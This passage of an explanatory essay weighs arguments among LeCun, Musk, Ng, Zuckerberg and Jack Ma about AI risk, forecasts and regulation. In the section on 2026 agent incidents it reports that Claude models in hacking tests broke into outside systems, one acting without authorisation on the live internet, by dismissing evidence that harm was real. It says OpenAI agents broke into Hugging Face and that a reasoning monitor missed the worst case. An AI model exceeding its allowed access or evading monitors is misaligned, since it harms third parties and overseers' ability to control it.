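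LeCun says the heads of AI companies have a financial interest in exaggerating their products. He has an interest in the opposite view, since he was raising $1 billion for his alternative (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*).

If LeCun is right about language models, Musk's predicted dates become less likely, but the danger remains. The machine LeCun hopes to build would understand the physical world and plan for itself how to reach an objective. Russell's coffee robot is that kind of machine, so the safeguards LeCun assumed in 2019 would matter even more for his own designs.

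### Early jetliners lost their wings

LeCun expects mistakes in the development of AI. In the 2019 debate he recalled that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts, and that engineers and lawmakers dealt with these faults as they appeared. In June 2023 he called the idea that people might stumble into a superintelligence and lose control before they noticed "just preposterous". Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that people were "not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, which are computing environments sealed off from the outside world.

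Musk told the governors in 2017 that reactive regulation was tolerable for aircraft, so he and LeCun agree about aviation but disagree about whether humanity would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence. Bengio worried in the debate that as systems grow more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react. Gradual progress helps only if the early failures are small, visible and similar to the later ones.

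Aviation is also an awkward example for someone who opposes early regulation. Airliners became safe partly because governments investigate every serious crash, certify each new type before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards.

### "Blatantly false predictions"

In May 2024 Musk advertised for researchers at xAI. According to Xataka On's *Elon Musk and Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Are Openly at War*, LeCun replied that they should join if they could stand a boss who said their work would be finished next year and would also kill everyone. The exchange soon turned personal. The two claims LeCun attributed to Musk don't contradict each other, and anyone who believed both would have good reason to worry.

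LeCun made two more substantial complaints that June. He wrote that research needs open publication, and that "secrecy hampers progress" and discourages talented people from joining. Shibu points out in *Meta's AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash* that xAI had published the model behind Grok in March. Openness matters to the argument from gradual progress because outside researchers can find faults that a company has missed, but a company cannot recall or correct a model once other people have copies.

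His second complaint was that Musk told the public "blatantly false predictions". His examples were AGI next year, a million robotaxis by 2020, and AGI killing us all unless we pause. Only the first two have dates by which they can be proved wrong. On extinction, Musk had said at a safety summit in November 2023 that there was "some chance, above zero", which is hard to call blatantly false.

His dated forecasts are easier to check.

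| When Musk said it | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A million robotaxis by 2020 | Wrong |
| 2022 | AGI by 2029 | Open |
| March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human by 2025 | Wrong |
| March 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined by 2029 | Open, but Musk now says about 2031 |
| Early 2025 | AI smarter than any single human in 2026 or 2027 | Open |

Musk's forecast for 2025 was wrong on any broad measure, since even the programming agents of early 2026 still failed many long tasks. Later in 2026, AI surpassed the best humans in parts of mathematics, so the trend was real even though his date was wrong. His 2022 forecast, which gave 2029 as the date, has aged better than its critics expected. They accused him in Fortune (2022) of misleading the public about how far the field still had to go, but 2029 no longer looks absurd.

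In 2024, Musk predicted that AI would surpass all of humanity combined in five years, and in July 2026 he still put it five years away. This is a good reason to discount his dates, but it is little evidence about the danger, because a forecaster who is always too early can still be right about what is coming.

### The pause letter and California's bill

LeCun and Ng opposed the pause letter in an online discussion in April 2023. They accepted government regulation of products that reach the public, but not of research and development. Ng doubted that anyone could enforce a pause without government power, and thought it would set a bad precedent for governments to halt a technology they did not understand. A year later, LeCun still thought it was "way too early" to regulate against existential risk, according to Quartz. His view that AI will progress gradually supports an objection Ng repeated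 in 2026, that a pause would delay safety fixes.

The same people took sides again in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill much milder than a pause. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan, test whether the models could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and keep a way to shut them down. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to a disaster. Musk called it a tough decision but said California should probably pass the bill, although it would have bound xAI too. LeCun and Ng opposed it. They argued that the state should regulate harmful uses, not the underlying technology, and that the risk of liability would discourage companies from publishing models for others to build on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it singled out models by size and cost, whether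 or not they were used in risky settings.

The worry about open publication was serious, because a developer cannot control what strangers do with a model it has given away. But LeCun had said in 2023 that large developers would anyway test powerful systems thoroughly before releasing them, and the bill would also have required roughly that. His case against the requirement assumes that competing companies will be careful without one, which Musk had denied in 2017.

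### The agent incidents of 2026

LeCun held the same view in 2026, but in interviews that year he mostly attacked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other heads of AI companies, not Musk. He told Axios that fears of extinction were "extremely destructive" as well as wrong, and that some high school students had become depressed after reading about them (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). The students' distress is a reason to speak carefully in public, but it does not affect whether the fears are justified.

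In October he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about that year's incidents, in which agents being tested had entered outside computer systems. He blamed the companies, telling Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable". He also said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

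Russell could have said the same of his coffee robot. He feared that machines would carry out their instructions too single-mindedly, and he never claimed that they would rebel.

Three weeks before that interview, Anthropic had published a detailed assessment of four such incidents involving its Claude models. In each, the company had told the model during a hacking exercise that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, much as LeCun did. In September it withdrew that description and found that the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that their surroundings were real, and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

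The researchers tested this by rerunning the model from the most serious incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped. A better sandbox would have prevented the incidents, as Anthropic also says, but it would not have made the model more careful.

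LeCun can find support in the same assessment. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no cooperation between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. In one case the model tried to abandon the exercise and broke into outside systems only when it could not. A machine seeking power would be unlikely to behave this way. However, Anthropic was judging its own products, and METR had agreed to an independent investigation but not yet completed one.

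Another incident that summer does not fit LeCun's explanation. The UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it did not get online through a leak.

Anthropic's later tests also bear on LeCun's hopes for gradual correction and guard machines. In a simulated version of the exercise, the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing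 real was at stake.

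## Jack Ma and Mark Zuckerberg: AI will help people, not threaten them

Eight days after Musk spoke to the governors in July 2017, a Facebook user asked Mark Zuckerberg about Musk's remarks during a live video Q&A. Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called them "pretty irresponsible", according to Lui (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*. He added that people needed to be careful about what they built and how others would use it.

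Zuckerberg argued that AI would save lives. In remarks quoted by Dazed, he said car accidents were still one of the top causes of death and that eliminating them with AI would be a dramatic improvement. IBTimes UK's *Billionaire bun fight* quotes him as saying, "If you're arguing against AI you're arguing against safer cars". He also expected AI to help doctors diagnose illness.

Musk answered on Twitter two days later that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". That does not answer Zuckerberg's point about cars, even if it is true. Zuckerberg responded the same evening with a post about AI in healthcare and driving, in which he also mentioned a prize that a Facebook research paper had just won. Vanian (2017) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* that many experts agreed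 with Zuckerberg. One was Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, who complained that he and others had tried and failed to teach Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers of AI".

### The cost of delay

Zuckerberg was right that caution can lead to deaths. Road accidents kill roughly 1.2 million people a year worldwide. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to another 1.2 million, and nobody would know which people the technology would have saved.

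But Musk was not arguing against safer cars, which Tesla was trying to build. Driving software and programs that read medical scans are narrow AI, and a regulator could have left both alone while restraining work on superintelligence. Useful applications are harder to separate from that work in 2026, because much of what they do now relies on general-purpose models. Even so, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2026 that companies were getting perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the value they could from existing AI. If he is right, people would keep benefiting from AI for years even if progress on new models stopped.

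Where caution does delay something useful, the delay's value depends on how much danger it removes. With eight billion people alive, a delay that leads to 1.2 million deaths still saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.015 percentage points. A reduction that large is easy to imagine if the risk is anywhere near Musk's 10 to 20 percent. If the risk is one in 10 million, as Andrew Ng told the Senate, removing it entirely would save only 800 lives on average, far fewer than the delay would lose.

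So the argument from benefits works only for someone who already thinks the danger is tiny or that delay would not reduce it. Zuckerberg could fairly reply that road deaths are certain, while the figures for extinction are guesses. That is a reason to distrust Musk's percentage, but not to assume the risk is zero.

### Forty-five minutes in Shanghai

Jack Ma put a broader case to Musk in person on 29 August 2019, when the two men opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai before a packed audience. They had 45 minutes, including some prepared questions from Chinese internet users, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI face-off*. In the rough transcript in Boreham and Ding's *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, Ma picks most of the topics. They went from AI to Mars, jobs and education, returned to AI with chess and Go, and finished with population,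 love and how long people might live.

Ma, who described himself as "not a tech guy", began by saying that 99.99 percent of people's predictions about the future had been wrong and that the rest were right by accident. When Musk asked whether that included this one, Ma joked, "Oh yeah!" But he went on to predict confidently that people would live to about 120 and that machines could never control them, and these forecasts are nearly worthless too if his opening claim is right. Unpredictable risks also call for precautions, just as a town that can't predict its floods still needs a flood wall.

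Ma was also sure that people would later solve problems they could not solve yet, and that they would correct their mistakes as they went. His confidence was mostly a matter of temperament. He said he never worried about things he could not solve, and that if nobody else could solve them either, "just let it be". LeCun makes the same argument but gives more engineering reasons for it.

### Can people make something smarter than themselves?

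Ma mainly argued that people had invented the computer, and that he had never seen a computer invent a human being. Citing "the science", he said it was impossible for humans to create anything smarter than themselves, and added that they could not even make a mosquito.

No such scientific law exists. Musk pointed out that there were once no humans at all and that people are not the last step in evolution. This is a good reply because evolution has no intelligence and still produced human intelligence, so a product can be smarter than whatever produced it. Ma's mosquito example is also weak, because although people can't build a mosquito, they have built aircraft that fly much faster and farther.

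When Ma asked for an example of something people had made that was smarter than people, Musk cited games. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. Musk then said that Alpha Zero had beaten AlphaGo 100 to 0, but the program that did so was AlphaGo Zero, Alpha Zero's predecessor. Its designers gave it the rules of Go and a method for learning from games against itself, but no human games to study. Because the program could learn this way, its designers did not need to be strong players.

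Ma replied that only stupid people would race against a car, and that people invented chess and Go to play with each other. This is sensible advice about how to spend one's time, but Ma is conceding that a machine can be better than its makers at a mental task, which leaves open how many mental tasks that covers. Also, a car does not decide where to go, which is an important difference from an AI agent.

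The list has grown since. Levent Alpöge, who worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, wrote that the model "began to leave me in awe", according to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Some of the best evidence against Ma comes from his own company. 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, describes how an Alibaba language model, Qwen3.8-Max, spent more than a month improving itself with no human involvement. It looked for its own weaknesses, designed experiments and built training data, completing 33 useful rounds. Together with other training methods, this raised its score on an independent index from 40 to 45. Musk had said in Shanghai that AI would eventually write its own software, and computers now help make programs smarter than themselves.

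### Clever machines and wise people

Ma was less consistent about this than his best-known lines suggest. Elsewhere in the same conversation, he said he was sure machines would be "much more clever than human beings". But he thought people would stay smarter, or wiser, and he explained the difference in several ways.

Ma said that cleverness comes from knowledge and smartness from experience. By that definition AlphaGo Zero was smart, because it learned entirely from playing. He later said that smart people know what they want and how to get it, while wise people know what they do not want. Researchers can test for something like this wisdom by giving a machine a task it ought to abandon and seeing whether it does. Anthropic's simulations of its hacking incident were roughly this kind of test, and its models often continued the task. By this measure Ma had a point about today's machines,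 but the newer models did better than the older one, so machines may not always lack this wisdom.

Ma also said that computers have chips and people have hearts, and that wisdom comes from the heart. If he meant feelings, it is hard to see what behaviour could show whether a machine had them. Musk asked him to name a specific thing people did better than computers, "and then let's see if that happens". Ma answered that people would invent other tools much cleverer than computers. Later he suggested love, which he said has no logic, whereas doing harm does. As an example of the logic in doing harm, he cited the payments company Ant, which trained software to recognise criminals' tricks.

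If Ma was right and machines become much cleverer than people without becoming wise, that would not be reassuring. A machine with enormous ability and poor judgement about when to stop is close to what Musk fears, and Stuart Russell's coffee robot is a simple example.

### A twelve-hour week

Ma thought people had spent the last 200 years understanding the outside world and that AI would help them understand themselves. He thought it would also give them more free time, as electricity had done in the evenings. His grandfather had visited three cities, his father 30 and he himself about 300, and he expected his grandchildren to visit 3,000. He said people should work three days a week, four hours a day, and that children should learn painting, singing and dancing because computers would always be better at remembering and calculating.

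Musk hardly disagreed. He thought AI would make jobs "kind of pointless" and that writing AI software would probably be the last job left. Ma's plan has a large gap, because he did not explain who would pay people a living wage for 12 hours' work a week. AI might bring a short working week, as it might bring safer cars, whether or not it later becomes dangerous.

### Musk's side of the conversation

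Musk told Ma that people wrongly imagine AI as a smart human. He expected it to be vastly smarter than the smartest person, and he used the comparison with chimpanzees that he repeated in 2026. He said the biggest mistake AI researchers make is to assume that they are intelligent. This was a gibe with a serious point, because researchers may find it hard to picture a mind well above their own, but it isn't evidence that anyone will build one soon.

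As evidence, Musk said that computers had mastered draughts, then chess, then Go, each with many more possible positions than the last. He thought reality was the same sort of problem with more "degrees of freedom", so machines were "guaranteed" to surpass people in every way unless civilisation ended first. His examples fell well short of supporting that guarantee. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise millions of times and learn from the score, but most of life has no such score. Language models have since partly overcome this difficulty by learning from text, yet some of their greatest successes have come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

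Musk's remedy was Neuralink, which develops implants to connect brains to computers. It is his own company, so he had a financial interest in promoting it. He said human speech carries perhaps a few hundred bits of information a second, so for a computer, talking to a person would be like "talking to a tree". A faster connection might help people keep up with a machine's output, but it would not by itself make the brain think faster.

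When Ma said that street-smart people were never scared of AI, Musk called this "famous last words". The remark proves nothing, but it does reflect how much worse the consequences could be if Ma was wrong. People might not get a chance to correct his mistake, whereas Musk's would have made them worry for nothing and perhaps wait longer for some inventions.

### Where they agreed, and what reporters made of it

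The two men agreed most readily about population. Musk said that, assuming AI was benign, population collapse would be the world's biggest problem in 20 years, and Ma "absolutely" agreed that it would be a huge challenge. Musk argued that population is easy to forecast because everyone who will be 20 in 20 years has already been born. Ma accepted this, although he had said that 99.99 percent of predictions about the future were wrong. China's population began to fall in 2022, though the world's is still growing. CGTN (2019) also listed their shared view that jobs would matter less.

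Few reporters thought the debate had gone well. The news agency report carried by BSS (2019) described pained expressions and raised eyebrows on both sides, and Wccftech complained of an "awkward 45 minutes" that reached no real conclusion. The Next Web's *Elon Musk seemed unhinged ‘debating’ AI with Jack Ma* (2019) gave the best explanation, which was that Ma wanted to discuss how the AI of the day could improve people's lives, while Musk wanted to discuss the end of humankind. That fits most of the 45 minutes, but they did disagree directly about whether people can make something smarter than themselves, and Musk had the stronger argument there.

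### Ma in 2025 and 2026

Ma now talks about AI with more urgency. In April 2025 he told Alibaba's staff that the aim was to make machines understand humans and "do things we can't", and that technologists were responsible for making sure AI supported humankind (Ding, in *Alibaba’s Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans*). In March 2026 he visited a school in Hangzhou with the company's leaders and said that AI's effect on society had exceeded all expectations and that no one was truly prepared for it (Chen, 2026, in *Jack Ma and Top Alibaba, Ant Executives Discuss Schooling Changes*). Peng, in *Jack Ma makes rare appearance with Alibaba leadership to discuss AI*, reports that he also expected some types of jobs to disappear, whereas in Shanghai he had told people not to worry about jobs.

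Many of Ma's other views have not changed. He still wants schools to spend less time on memorising, and he repeated his line about chips and hearts. In January he said the real divide in the age of AI would be in "curiosity, imagination and creativity", not technology (TechNode (2026)). He sees AI as a great upheaval for schools and workers, but has not adopted Musk's fear that it could end humanity.

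Alibaba, which Ma co-founded, is now trying to build the kind of AI he called impossible. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that its primary objective was AGI. Yicai's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* reports that he predicted in September 2026 that machines would ultimately do 99.9 percent of cognitive work, as he said they already do with physical work.

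### Zuckerberg's new argument

Zuckerberg has changed his mind on more points than Ma has. In 2017 he talked about AI in cars and medicine. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, he wrote that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". He now agrees with Musk about how capable AI will become and roughly about when. But he is still surprised that so many AI developers talk of doom, and he does not understand why anyone who expects the worst would rush to build the technology.

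Zuckerberg no longer argues only from AI's benefits. He argues that safety comes from a balance of power, so companies should give everyone a superintelligent assistant instead of letting a few institutions control the technology. In July he had called it "literally impossible" for one benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everybody at once, meaning that it could not pursue what each person wants (Knapp (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*).

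People want incompatible things, and one company or government with sole control of a superintelligence would be frightening. But nearly everybody wants to stay alive, so a machine could be safe in the sense that concerns Musk without satisfying every human wish. A balance of power also works best when each side can defend itself. It would protect people less if a weapon were easier to use than to stop, or if all the assistants had the same hidden fault.

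In September Zuckerberg rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. He wrote that people won't want agents that are misaligned with them, so laboratories have a "strong natural incentive" to fix the problem. As an example, he said Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking competitors to do the same (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

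The incentive is real and should make agents more obedient to the people who pay for them, but it protects everyone else much less. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any customer could reject them. The incentive also depends on customers surviving a bad product, since otherwise they can't punish the company that made it. Competition rewards whoever releases first, as Musk told the governors in 2017.

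Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, seems less confident than Zuckerberg. In November 2026 he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. If he is right, giving everyone a superintelligence would not give them control of it. Wang shares Zuckerberg's wish for people to have more power over their own lives, according to Giella, but he thinks the industry will have to leave its "default path" for that to happen.
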